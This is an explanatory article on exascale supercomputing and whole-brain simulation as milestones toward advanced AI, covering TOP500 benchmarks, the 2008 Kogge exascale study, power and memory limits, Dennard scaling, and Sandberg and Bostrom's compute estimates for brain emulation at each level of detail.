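# Exascale Computing and Whole-Brain Simulation as Computing Milestones, and Whether They Depend on Continued Hardware Scaling

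## What exascale computing, brain simulation and hardware scaling are

Exascale computing means running a computer at 10^18 (a billion billion) or more arithmetic operations a second. Whole-brain simulation means running a model of all or nearly all the neurons in a brain and the connections between them. For about two decades, forecasters have used both as milestones on the way to advanced AI. Some estimates of the human brain's processing power fall near the exascale mark, so exascale looked like the point where hardware would catch up with the brain. A sufficiently faithful simulation of a human brain, if it worked, would have human intelligence. By November 2026, five publicly ranked computers ran at exascale, and a research group in China had simulated a network with as many neurons as a human brain has. The significance of either achievement depends on definitions, because people use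 both "exaflop" and "brain simulation" for very different things.

### Measuring computing speed

The usual unit of computing speed is the FLOP/s, one floating-point operation per second. A floating-point number is a computer's form of scientific notation, made up of a string of digits and an exponent that sets the position of the point. Each prefix is a thousand times larger than the one before: giga (10^9), tera (10^12), peta (10^15), exa (10^18) and zetta (10^21).

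A computer's speed depends on the width of the numbers it works with. Scientific simulation mostly uses 64-bit numbers (FP64), which carry about sixteen decimal digits, because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The neural networks of today's AI can use much less precise numbers, with 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and a 4-bit number can take only sixteen different values. Narrower numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so the same chip can process many more of them per second. Tom's Hardware's *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* gives the speed of Lux, a machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, as 317 petaflops (about a third of an exaflop) at 64 bits, 20 exaflops at 8 bits and 40 exaflops at 4 bits. A press release could fairly call Lux a 40-exaflop computer, even though it falls well short of one exaflop in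 the 64-bit arithmetic that most scientific simulation uses.

That standard comes from TOP500, a project that has ranked the world's 500 fastest computers twice a year since 1993. TOP500 distinguishes peak speed from sustained speed. Peak speed is a theoretical maximum, calculated by multiplying the number of operations the hardware can complete per clock cycle by the number of cycles per second. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of an Itanium 2, an Intel processor of the early 2000s, which completed four operations per cycle at 1.5 billion cycles per second, for a peak of 6 gigaflops. Sustained speed is what the machine achieves on a real program. TOP500 ranks computers by their sustained speed on one program, the Linpack benchmark (HPL).

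Linpack solves a large system of linear equations, Ax = b, in which A is a dense matrix of random numbers. For n equations, the prescribed method takes about (2/3)n³ operations, and the score is that count divided by the running time. With ten million equations the count is about 6.7 × 10^20, so a machine that finishes in eleven minutes has sustained roughly 10^18 FLOP/s. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prohibits algorithms that need fewer operations, as well as computing in low precision and then refining the answer. "Exascale" below means 10^18 FLOP/s sustained on this test in 64-bit arithmetic.

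The Linpack test overstates the speed a machine can reach on other realistic programs, including brain simulations. Ten million equations give a matrix of 10^14 entries, and the processor performs millions of operations for each entry, so it seldom has to wait for memory. LineShine, the Chinese machine that has led the ranking since June 2026, sustained 2.198 exaflops on Linpack, about 80 percent of its peak according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). IT-Online reports that it reached 22 petaflops, one percent of its Linpack score, on HPCG, a companion benchmark built to resemble data-heavy scientific work. TOP500's *About* acknowledges that no other realistic application uses a machine as efficiently as Linpack does, and that buyers can't use a machine's rank to judge how it will run other programs.

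### Neurons, synapses and their models

A neuron is a nerve cell that signals by spikes, brief electrical pulses of about a millisecond. A synapse is a junction where a spike in one neuron raises or lowers the voltage of another, usually through a chemical released into the gap between them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) puts the human brain at 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, or nearly 1,200 synapses per neuron. It places about 16 billion of the neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and the other 70 billion in the structures beneath and behind it.

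A common computer model of this is the spiking neural network. Its simplest widely used neuron, the leaky integrate-and-fire model, keeps track of a single voltage V, which obeys

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + R·I(t).

Arriving spikes produce the input current I(t), which pushes the voltage V up or down. R is the cell's electrical resistance. Between inputs, the voltage leaks back towards its resting value V_rest at a rate set by the time constant τ. When V crosses a threshold, the model neuron emits a spike and resets, and the spike reaches its targets after a delay. The model leaves out the cell's branching shape, its ion channels and nearly all of its chemistry.

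Anyone building a brain simulation must choose its level of detail, meaning the finest biological structure it represents. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, set out eleven levels in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), the field's founding technical study. The levels start with abstract modules of thought and whole brain regions, reach spiking neurons at level 4 and the electrical behaviour of parts of cells at level 5, then continue through metabolism and proteins to single molecules and quantum effects. Computing requirements rise steeply as the detail becomes finer.

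The real-time factor measures a brain simulation's speed. It is the computing time divided by the biological time simulated, so a program that takes 100 seconds to simulate one second of brain activity has a real-time factor of 100.

### Simulation and emulation

Researchers often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably, which causes a lot of confusion about progress. In Sandberg and Bostrom's usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces their internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

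Sandberg and Bostrom also define the distinction formally. Suppose a brain has a state x(t) that changes by a rule f in response to inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A computer model has its own rule F and its own outputs. If the model starts in a matching state and gives the same outputs within some tolerance, it simulates the brain. If F is also the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states, it emulates the brain. The strict version is too demanding, since even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and a tiny initial error then grows until the model and the original diverge. They therefore suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise.

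*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the practical difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary omits, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

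A network of 86 billion integrate-and-fire neurons, wired at random with about as many synapses as a human brain has, would be a brain-scale simulation, a term that refers only to size. It would even meet Zanichelli and colleagues' threshold for a "whole brain" model, which is at least 90 percent of the neurons in the target brain. It would not be an emulation, because the rule f depends on which neuron connects to which, and nobody's brain has this wiring. The network would therefore hold no one's memories or skills. Nor would it simulate any person's behaviour by the formal definition; it is a "simulation" only in the looser sense of a model with some of a brain's properties. On the connectivity scale used by Zanichelli and colleagues, random wiring counts as pure simulation, and a minimal brain emulation requires an accurate connectome, a complete map of the neurons and their verified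 connections.

The largest existing models fall somewhere between those extremes. Feng and colleagues used brain scans to decide how many neurons to place in each of about 20,000 small volumes and how densely to connect one volume with another. A random-number generator then picks the individual synapses within those constraints. The program can discard a synapse and regenerate it from a numerical seed when a spike arrives. This works only because the synapse carries no information of its own, so it would not work for a measured connectome.

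Whole-brain emulation usually means reproducing one particular brain closely enough to keep most of its memories and skills. Sandberg and Bostrom list a less demanding goal just below it, a "species generic" emulation that has the full human range of behaviour and learning but no particular person's memories. The generic version might be just as useful to someone interested in machine intelligence.

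### Moore's law and Dennard scaling

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the pace to about every two years, and that version became known as Moore's law. It describes an industry trend that no physical principle guarantees. The law is about the number of transistors, the tiny switches from which chips are built, and does not by itself imply that they run faster or use less power.

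For about three decades, a second regularity let engineers fit more and faster transistors on a chip without raising the heat it gave off per square centimetre. Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM showed in 1974 that this was possible if a transistor's dimensions and voltage shrank together. The power a switching transistor draws is roughly P = CV²f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it must move per volt), V the voltage and f the clock frequency. If every length shrinks by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area. Capacitance and voltage both fall by 1.4 and the frequency can rise by 1.4, so each transistor draws half the power and the heat per square centimetre stays the same.

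The bargain ended in the mid-2000s because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor switches on at a threshold voltage, and lowering that threshold makes the current that leaks through a switched-off transistor grow exponentially. Designers held the supply near one volt, and the arithmetic changed:

| Effect of shrinking lengths by 1.4 | Voltage falls too | Voltage stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
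| Transistors per unit of area | doubles | doubles |
| Possible clock frequency | up 1.4 times | up 1.4 times |
| Energy per switching event | down 2.8 times | down 1.4 times |
| Heat per unit of area at that frequency | unchanged | doubles |

Chips could not shed twice the heat with every generation, so clock frequencies stalled at a few gigahertz. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to do more work in parallel. LineShine's processors run at 1.55 gigahertz, almost exactly the clock speed of the old Itanium 2. But each has 304 cores, or separate processing units, and peaks at about 60 teraflops, ten thousand times the Itanium's peak. Nearly all of that gain comes from doing more operations in each cycle. A program benefits only if its work can be divided into pieces that run in parallel.

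### Three meanings of hardware scaling

"Hardware scaling" can refer to increases in operations per watt, operations per dollar, or the size of the machine. A computer's speed equals its operations per second per watt times the watts it draws, and also its operations per second per dollar times the dollars spent. A bigger budget can therefore make up for technology that has stopped improving, at least for a while.

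Dennard scaling used to raise operations per watt almost automatically. Exascale machines of similar speed can still differ widely on this measure. According to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, Germany's JUPITER Booster sustains 1.0 exaflop on 15.79 megawatts, while Aurora in Illinois needs 38.70 megawatts for 1.012 exaflops. That is about 63 gigaflops per watt for JUPITER and 26 for Aurora.

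Operations per dollar depends on prices as well as engineering. Halving a chip's price doubles its operations per dollar but leaves its operations per watt unchanged. Operations per dollar can also fall while the technology improves. Only 27 new systems entered the TOP500 ranking in November 2026, the fewest ever. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* reports TOP500's explanation that technical progress has not slowed, but AI companies are buying so much hardware that memory and other components have become hard to get.

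Machine size depends on money, electricity and floor space, and its growth has moved to AI data centres. Analysts measure their capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 AI chips that would supply the same computing power. ITPro, citing the research company Epoch AI, gives a total of 15.8 million H100-equivalents at the largest known sites in November 2026, including 2.1 million at the two biggest. An H100 is rated at about 10^15 operations a second at 16 bits, so those two sites have a combined peak of roughly two zettaflops in low precision. These totals do not measure exascale performance in the Linpack sense and cannot be converted directly into Linpack totals.

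### Why a slowdown seemed to delay both milestones

According to *What is an exaflop?*, the first machine to lead the TOP500, in June 1993, reached 59.7 gigaflops. LineShine is about 37 million times faster, equivalent to doubling every sixteen months for 33 years. Moore's law alone, at one doubling every two years, would account for a factor of about 90,000. The remaining factor of about 400 came from other sources, including higher clock speeds in the early years and ever larger machines, so the growth in TOP500 performance combines all three kinds of scaling.

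The trend was also smooth enough to tempt forecasters to extrapolate it. To predict when a brain could be emulated, Sandberg and Bostrom describe choosing a level of detail, estimating the computing it needs, and finding the year in which the trend reaches that much computing at a given price. Predicting an exascale date from the same kind of trend line takes even less work. If both milestones are points on one rising curve, a slowdown delays both, and advanced AI with them. The essayist Gwern Branwen drew this inference when he wrote about how Moore's law might slow. Whether it holds depends on which kind of scaling has slowed, and on whether a lack of computing power was what held back each milestone.

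## The exascale target: how it was set, missed and met

In 2007 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, asked a group of about twenty engineers whether ordinary progress would make computers a thousand times more powerful by 2015. The group, led by Peter Kogge, a computer architect at the University of Notre Dame, reported in 2008 that ordinary progress would not be enough. *Extreme Scale Computing Studies* (Richards and Campbell, 2010) reprints the full report and its follow-up studies.

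The date was ambitious from the start. The group counted the Cray 2 of 1985 as the first gigaflop machine and Intel's ASCI Red of 1997 as the first teraflop machine. IBM's Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed a petaflop in June 2008. Each thousandfold increase had taken eleven or twelve years, and DARPA wanted the next one in seven. Sterling and Kogge (2008), in *An Overview of Exascale Architecture Challenges*, count more than fourteen years from the first workshop on petaflop computing, in 1994, to a working machine.

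### The 20-megawatt budget and the four obstacles

Kogge's group required an exascale supercomputer to exceed 10^18 FLOP/s on Linpack, fit into 500 racks and draw at most 20 megawatts for its electronics. They chose 20 megawatts to leave some room above the largest machines of the day. A much higher limit would have restricted exascale computers to a few strategic defence sites. Reaching 10^18 FLOP/s on 20 megawatts requires 50 gigaflops per watt, or 20 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. Roadrunner ran at about 0.44 gigaflops per watt, so efficiency had to rise more than a hundredfold.

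The group worried most about energy. With the fast circuits of 2007, the arithmetic units of an exaflop machine alone would have used more than 20 megawatts. Aggressive circuit design might have halved that. Moving data looked even harder. The group estimated that carrying one bit across one level of the machine, such as between neighbouring chips or between racks, would take 1 to 3 picojoules. Moving a 64-bit number would therefore take 64 to 192 picojoules per level, several times the 20 picojoules available for the whole operation. A program could stay within that limit only if it used each number many times after fetching it.

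The group sketched three machines to see how far 2015 technology would fall short. The first used conventional server processors and was barely more efficient than the machines of 2007. The second used many simple low-power processors, like those in IBM's Blue Gene, and missed the target by a factor of ten. The third was designed from scratch with circuits and memory chips that nobody had tried commercially at scale, and it still missed by a factor of more than three.

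Memory was the next obstacle. The group estimated that an exascale machine would need about 10 petabytes (10^16 bytes) of main memory just to run Linpack in a reasonable time, and ten times as much to handle the range of problems that scientists were preparing for petaflop machines. They expected the memory chips of the mid-2010s to hold a gigabyte each, so every petabyte would take a million chips, each of which would draw power and could fail. Under an old rule of thumb, a computer should have one byte of memory for each operation per second. The follow-up study on software projected that exascale machines would have as little as a hundredth of that.

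Parallelism was a problem because clock speeds had stalled. To reach 10^18 operations a second at roughly one gigahertz, a machine must perform a billion operations in every clock cycle, about a thousand times as many as the largest machines of 2007 could start at once. Programmers would have to break each problem into that many pieces and keep all of them supplied with data. According to the group, programmers had needed the previous decade to learn to use ten times as many processors efficiently.

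The last obstacle was hardware failure, which becomes more frequent as a machine gets bigger. If a part fails on average once in fifty years, a machine with 100,000 such parts loses one about every four and a half hours. Supercomputers traditionally cope by checkpointing, which means stopping at intervals to copy their memory to disk so that a failed job can restart from the last copy. On some machines with a lot of memory, this already took up to half the running time. Richards and Campbell call checkpointing "a non-starter" at exascale, where a machine would have more memory to copy and more frequent failures, and might spend all its time saving its work.

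### The date slips from 2015 to 2022

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories buy most of the country's largest computers, soon settled on a later date, 2018, in *Architectures and Technology for Extreme Scale Computing*, a report from a December 2009 workshop. Confidence then fell further. Shekhar Borkar of Intel, who had sat on Kogge's committee, reviewed the same obstacles in *Exascale Computing* (Borkar, 2013) and asked in the subtitle whether exascale was "a fact or a fiction".

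Horst Simon, then deputy director of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and one of the compilers of the TOP500, bet $2,000 that nobody would reach exascale by 2020. His case relied heavily on the energy needed to move data. He was right about the date. TOP500 (2020) still ranked Japan's Fugaku first that November, at a sustained 442 petaflops. The public ranking may not show who reached exascale first, though. insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) notes that China is known to have several exascale-class machines that it has not submitted, and press reports in late 2021 credited two of them with more than an exaflop. Simon would have won even by those reports, since they dated the first Chinese result to 2021.

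Problems at a single chipmaker, Intel, held up Aurora. Intel and the Department of Energy announced the machine in 2015 as a 180-petaflop computer for Argonne National Laboratory, due in 2018. Intel then cancelled the processor it had planned to use. In 2017 they replaced the design with an exascale one due in 2021, which would have made Aurora the first American exascale computer. The new design relied on a graphics processor that Intel had yet to finish, and in 2020 the company admitted that its next manufacturing process was about a year behind schedule. Aurora passed an exaflop in May 2024.

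By then Frontier, at Oak Ridge, had held the American record for two years. Frontier uses AMD processors made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, so Intel's delay did not affect it. In May 2022 it sustained 1.102 exaflops on 21.1 megawatts. That is 52 gigaflops per watt, slightly better than the efficiency Kogge's group had asked for by 2015.

The group's historical chart suggests that the delay came mostly from setting the date too early. The chart shows the efficiency of the leading machines rising by 44 percent a year. Starting from Roadrunner in 2008, growth at that rate reaches 50 gigaflops per watt in 2021. To meet the 2015 date, efficiency would have had to almost double every year. Kogge's group had doubted that the industry could keep up the old pace, because supply voltages had stopped falling, but the actual average between Roadrunner and Frontier was about 41 percent a year, close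 to the earlier rate.

### What closed the gap

Frontier in 2022 was about 1,070 times faster than Roadrunner because it drew nine times as much power and did about 119 times as many operations per watt. At Roadrunner's efficiency, an exaflop machine would have needed about 2.3 gigawatts, the output of two large nuclear reactors.

Much of the improvement in efficiency came from accelerators, chips that do large amounts of similar arithmetic alongside a general-purpose processor. Most descend from graphics processors. A general-purpose processor uses much of its energy selecting instructions and fetching what they need. An accelerator applies one instruction to many numbers at once, which spreads that overhead over more arithmetic. Manufacturers also made transistors smaller and stacked memory chips right beside the processor, which shortened the data transfers that used the most energy.

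Accelerators turned out not to be essential. A Chinese group has simulated a network the size of a human brain on LineShine, which uses only general-purpose processors, though ones with very wide arithmetic units. Each of LineShine's 13.8 million cores can complete 128 operations per cycle, so the whole machine can complete about 1.8 billion, much as the 2008 study predicted. Programmers do not have to write 1.8 billion threads, because most of the parallelism is inside each core.

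The memory estimate was also close. Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), who compile the TOP500, record that LineShine solved a system of 37.6 million equations for its Linpack score. At eight bytes per entry, the matrix takes up 11.3 petabytes, compared with the 10 petabytes Kogge's group predicted. But that is only about 0.005 bytes for each operation per second, so the shortage of memory relative to arithmetic is also real.

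Failures are still a problem, but operators have learned to manage them. In late 2022 Justin Whitt, who directed the Frontier project, said that a machine of that size goes hours rather than days between failures. LineShine's Linpack run lasted about four and a half hours, calculated from its matrix size and score. Scientific jobs can take much longer, and they still recover from failures by saving their state and restarting, despite the warning that this would not work.

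### The five machines of November 2026

The speeds and power figures below for the five exascale machines come from Tom's Hardware; the last two columns follow by division.

| Machine | Passed one exaflop on the list | Linpack speed (exaflops) | Power (megawatts) | Gigaflops per watt | Megawatts per exaflop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | June 2026 | 2.198 | 42.2 | 52 | 19.2 |
| El Capitan (US) | November 2024 | 1.809 | 29.7 | 61 | 16.4 |
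| Frontier (US) | May 2022 | 1.353 | 24.6 | 55 | 18.2 |
| Aurora (US) | May 2024 | 1.012 | 38.7 | 26 | 38.2 |
| JUPITER Booster (Germany) | November 2025 | 1.000 | 15.8 | 63 | 15.8 |

Only JUPITER, which also serves brain modellers at Jülich, meets the 2008 power limit of 20 megawatts as written. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) records its score as 1.000 exaflops, so it just reached the threshold, ten years after DARPA's date. LineShine, El Capitan and Frontier all draw more than 20 megawatts, but they are also faster, and each uses less than 20 megawatts per exaflop. Aurora draws almost twice the limit, so it would probably have passed the Kogge group's test on speed but failed it on power.

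The limit on floor space was much easier to meet than the limit on electricity. Frontier occupies 74 cabinets, and the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026) lists 92 for LineShine, both far below the limit of 500. Kogge's group had also wanted a petaflop machine for a single university department or company division that would fit in one or two racks and draw 100 to 200 kilowatts. KAIROS, a small French system that leads the ranking for energy efficiency, sustains 3 petaflops on about 42 kilowatts, according to figures in IT-Online.

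Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500* concludes that China got to first place through scale and electricity rather than efficiency. This is true of LineShine's lead over El Capitan, since with El Capitan's 29.7 megawatts, LineShine's technology would deliver about 1.55 exaflops and rank second. But scale and electricity explain less well how China reached exascale at all, because LineShine is as efficient as Frontier was in 2022 and twice as efficient as Aurora, despite American export controls on advanced chips.

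### A slow year on the TOP500

The same edition of the list had 27 new machines, compared with 45 in November 2025, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025). The combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines rose by 4.4 percent in six months, to 19.57 exaflops. At that pace the total would take eight years to double, whereas over the previous six years it had doubled about every two years.

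The slow growth was uneven. TOP500 (2026) reports no change among the ten fastest machines but rising thresholds further down. According to Tom's Hardware, the speed needed to enter the list rose by 7 percent, and the speed of the fiftieth machine rose by 12 percent. South Korea's Hanggang, the fastest newcomer, ranked twelfth with 343 petaflops.

TOP500's organisers support their explanation that AI data centres are taking the chips and memory with an estimate, reproduced by ITPro, that five large American cloud companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. On this account, the industry is still building very large machines, but their owners run commercial AI on them and have no reason to spend hours on Linpack. The component shortage is well documented, so the explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cover everything. The ten most energy-efficient machines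 did not change either, and national laboratories replace their largest computers only every five years or so. Oak Ridge expects its next one, Discovery, in 2028.

Earlier slowdowns suggest that a single edition of the list is weak evidence of a trend. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates a slowdown in the list's growth to 2008 and attributes it to the end of Dennard scaling. In November 2020 the organisers again reported flattening growth, with the fewest new entries since 1993. Frontier followed eighteen months later, with a Linpack score almost half the whole list's 2020 total.

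### Different kinds of exaflop

Even within 64-bit arithmetic, the order of the exascale machines depends on whether peak or sustained speed is compared. Scientific American's *China's LineShine tops global rankings* reports that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory rates El Capitan at 2.821 exaflops, although the machine sustained only 1.809 on Linpack. LineShine's theoretical peak is 2.736 exaflops, so El Capitan would still be the world's fastest computer if the TOP500 ranked machines by peak speed.

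HPCG, the companion benchmark for data-heavy work, also solves a system of equations, but each equation involves only a few neighbouring unknowns. Physical simulations often produce such systems because the temperature or pressure at a point depends directly on the points next to it. The program fetches each eight-byte matrix entry from memory and uses it for only two operations, one multiplication and one addition. To match LineShine's Linpack speed, a machine would have to read almost nine exabytes a second from memory. No machine can read that fast, so the processors are idle most of the time.

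HPL-MxP, the mixed-precision benchmark, has the opposite bias. It solves a dense system like Linpack's, but lets the machine do most of the work in low precision. The machine then computes how far the rough answer is from satisfying the equations, corrects it, and repeats both steps until the result is as accurate as a 64-bit calculation. Allowing low precision favours chips built for AI. The HPCG scores below come from TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), and the mixed-precision scores come from IT-Online.

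| Machine | Linpack (exaflops) | HPCG (exaflops) | HPCG as share of Linpack | HPL-MxP (exaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 2.198 | 0.0220 | 1.0% | 7.92 |
| El Capitan | 1.809 | 0.0174 | 1.0% | 16.7 |
| Frontier | 1.353 | 0.0141 | 1.0% | 11.4 |
| Aurora | 1.012 | 0.0056 | 0.6% | 11.6 |

LineShine drops from first to fourth in mixed precision because it has no low-precision accelerators. No machine is near exascale on HPCG, where the best score would have to rise 45-fold. Fugaku, the leader of 2020, scores 16 petaflops on that test and still beats Frontier and Aurora, even though its Linpack score is less than half of Aurora's. Between Fugaku and LineShine, the best Linpack result rose fivefold, while the best HPCG result rose by less than 40 percent. Programs whose speed depends on reading memory, which may well include brain simulations, have therefore gained much less from the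 exascale era than the headline figures suggest.

Lux, the new Oak Ridge machine whose advertised speeds range from a third of an exaflop to 40 exaflops, has now also run Linpack. The Vanguard USA (2026) reports a result of 221 petaflops, about 70 percent of the machine's rated 64-bit speed and about one ninetieth of the 20 exaflops quoted for 8-bit arithmetic. Lux ranks fourteenth in the world on Linpack.

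### Proposals for zettascale

The next thousandfold step after exascale is zettascale, or 10^21 FLOP/s. Pat Gelsinger, then chief executive of Intel, said in October 2021 that his company was aiming to reach it in 2027. The fastest listed machine in late 2026 was still about 450 times too slow on Linpack, so that date looks out of reach for 64-bit arithmetic.

Electricity is again the main difficulty. A machine with an efficiency of 60 gigaflops per watt, about what El Capitan achieves, would need

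10^21 FLOP/s ÷ (6 × 10^10 FLOP/s per watt) ≈ 1.7 × 10^10 watts,

or about 17 gigawatts. That is the output of some seventeen large nuclear reactors, for one computer. To fit the 20-megawatt budget of 2008, the machine would have to be more than 800 times as efficient as El Capitan.

In February 2023 Lisa Su, the chief executive of AMD, extrapolated past efficiency gains to about 2035 and projected a zettaflop machine drawing about 500 megawatts. That would require roughly 2,000 gigaflops per watt, 33 times El Capitan's efficiency. If efficiency grew as fast as it did between Roadrunner and Frontier, reaching that level would take about ten years. Progress among exascale machines has since been much slower. JUPITER is only 21 percent more efficient than Frontier was three and a half years earlier, a gain of about 6 percent a year. At that rate, a 500-megawatt zettaflop machine would be about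 sixty years away. Two machines are weak evidence for a trend, and chipmakers have focused on low precision, but it would be unwise to assume that the old rate will return for 64-bit work.

Japan's FugakuNEXT, which the research institute RIKEN is developing with Fujitsu and Nvidia for around 2030, would come close to a zettaflop by a different definition. It is planned to reach about 600 exaflops within 40 megawatts, or 15,000 gigaflops per watt. That figure counts 8-bit operations and includes the speedup from hardware that skips multiplications by zero.

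## How much computing a human brain emulation would need

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating a human brain with simplified spiking neurons would take 10^18 FLOP/s, a speed the Frontier supercomputer passed in 2022. They estimated 10^22 FLOP/s for a brain with realistic electrical currents and 10^43 FLOP/s for one simulated molecule by molecule. Joseph Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is probably enough to do any task a human brain can do. The highest and lowest of these estimates differ by a factor of 10^28, mostly because one is for simulating the brain's molecules and the other is for matching its abilities.

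An emulation has to copy the brain's mechanism, and the computing it needs depends on how detailed the copy is. A machine that only has to match the brain's useful work can use any method that gives the right answers, as a pocket calculator does arithmetic without imitating neurons. Matching the work could take far less computing than copying the mechanism. It can't require more, because a good enough copy would also do the work.

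### The roadmap's figures, level by level

Sandberg and Bostrom estimate the computing needed at each level of detail by multiplying the number of items the model must track by the operations needed to update one item and the updates each item needs per second. They estimate memory by multiplying the number of items by the bytes per item. The years below come from their extrapolation of supercomputer speeds and memory prices.

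| Level | What the model tracks | Operations × updates per second | Processing (FLOP/s) | Year for processing | Memory (terabytes) | Year for memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Populations | 10^13 connections among 10^8 groups of neurons | 1 × 10^2 | 10^15 | 2008 | 50 | 2008 |
| 4. Spiking network | 10^15 connections among 10^11 neurons | 10 × 10^3 | 10^18 | 2019 | 8,000 | 2019 |
| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^15 compartments, 10 variables in each | 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^22 | 2033 | 10,000 | 2019 |
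| 6. Metabolome | 10^16 compartments, 100 chemicals in each | 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^25 | 2044 | 10^6 | 2029 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^16 compartments, 1,000 proteins and other chemicals in each | 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^26 | 2048 | 10^7 | 2034 |
| 8. Protein complexes | the same, with 10 states per protein | 10^3 × 10^4 | 10^27 | 2052 | 10^8 | 2038 |
| 9. Location of complexes | the same, with 100 states or locations per protein | 10^3 × 10^6 | 10^30 | 2063 | 10^9 | 2043 |
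| 10. Single molecules | 10^25 molecules | 10^3 × 10^15 | 10^43 | 2111 | 3 × 10^14 | 2069 |

Levels 1 and 2, abstract modules and whole brain regions, have no processing figure because nobody knows how much computing a module or region does. Level 11, quantum effects, has none either.

At level 3, the model tracks only the average activity of groups of about a thousand neurons. Level 4 adds individual spikes. Its time step is one millisecond because some synapses strengthen or weaken depending on which of two neurons fired first, with a precision of under five milliseconds. Each connection takes eight bytes, four to record which neurons it joins and four for its current state.

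Level 5 drops the assumption that a neuron has a single voltage. Modellers divide its branches into compartments, segments short enough for the voltage to be nearly uniform within each one. They then track the ion channels, pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane. The standard description, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, treats each compartment as a small circuit:

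C dV/dt = I − Σ g_k (V − E_k).

C is the membrane's capacitance and I is the current flowing in. Channels of type k have a conductance g_k and pull the voltage V towards their own equilibrium value E_k. The conductances rise and fall with the voltage, and tracking them makes the model computationally demanding. By one count that Sandberg and Bostrom use, a single-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neuron takes 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond, compared with five for an integrate-and-fire neuron. Ion channels open in about a tenth of a millisecond, so the model needs 10,000 time steps per simulated second.

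The deeper levels add chemistry. Level 6 tracks the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules in every compartment, and level 7 adds proteins and the activity of genes. Levels 8 and 9 distinguish the forms proteins take and their locations in the cell. At level 10 the model follows each molecule in steps of a femtosecond (10^-15 seconds), which accounts for most of the jump to 10^43.

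The emulated brain would also need a body and surroundings to react to. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that rendering a convincing environment would take several hundred teraflops, which is negligible compared with the brain emulation itself at level 4 and the more detailed levels below it.

### Mistakes in the figures

Multiplying the level 4 inputs gives 10^19 FLOP/s, not the printed 10^18, a discrepancy Carlsmith also noticed. On the same trend, the extra factor of ten would move the date from 2019 to about 2023.

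Level 5 has a similar problem, except that its total may be too high. The printed 10^22 assumes 1,000 operations per 0.1-millisecond step, but the table lists 1,000 operations per millisecond, which would make the total 10^21. An appendix gives only 1.2 × 10^18 for the same number of Hodgkin-Huxley compartments, apparently because it uses 1,200 operations per second instead of 1,200 per millisecond.

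A 2006 simulation supports the higher figures. Researchers ran 22 million Hodgkin-Huxley neurons, each with six compartments, and 11 billion synapses on an IBM Blue Gene rated at 11.5 teraflops. One second of activity took 5,942 seconds to compute. Running in real time would therefore have required a rated speed of about 6 million FLOP/s per synapse, or 6 × 10^21 FLOP/s for the roadmap's 10^15 synapses. The arithmetic itself would need less, because some of the rated speed must have gone unused.

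The projected years also don't match their stated budgets. The processing column is labelled as the earliest year for $1 million, but its 2008 entry is Roadrunner, which cost about $100 million, and the later dates follow the trend from there. Sandberg and Bostrom's own price formula gives 2026 for level 4 and 2041 for level 5 on a $1 million budget. They also suggest subtracting 11 years for a $1 billion project. For level 4, that moves the column's date from 2019 to 2008, when by their formula $1 billion bought about 10 petaflops, a hundredth of what level 4 requires.

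All these dates assume the faster of two trends, in which supercomputers improve tenfold every 3.7 years. If performance per dollar grew only as fast as it had for ordinary computers, tenfold every 6.4 years, the dates for levels 4, 5, 6 and 10 would be 2042, 2068, 2087 and 2201.

The memory and processing dates are easy to confuse because 2019 is the memory date for levels 4 and 5 and also the processing date for level 4. For an electrophysiological emulation, 2019 is the year its state would fit in memory, fourteen years before a computer could run it in real time. LineShine now has more memory than either level needs, but that doesn't confirm the 2019 memory date, which assumed a budget of $1 million. Sources also quote the overall range differently. Zanichelli and colleagues give it as 10^15 to 10^30, which leaves out single molecules.

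### Which level would be enough

Whether a brain can be emulated at level 4 or 5 depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, which means that large-scale behaviour is insensitive to small-scale details. For example, an engineer can predict what a computer program will do from its bits, without following the currents in each transistor. In turbulence, however, small eddies keep changing the large ones, so a simulation can't leave out the small ones. If the brain has a scale below which details stop mattering, an emulation can ignore everything smaller. Otherwise, Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible.

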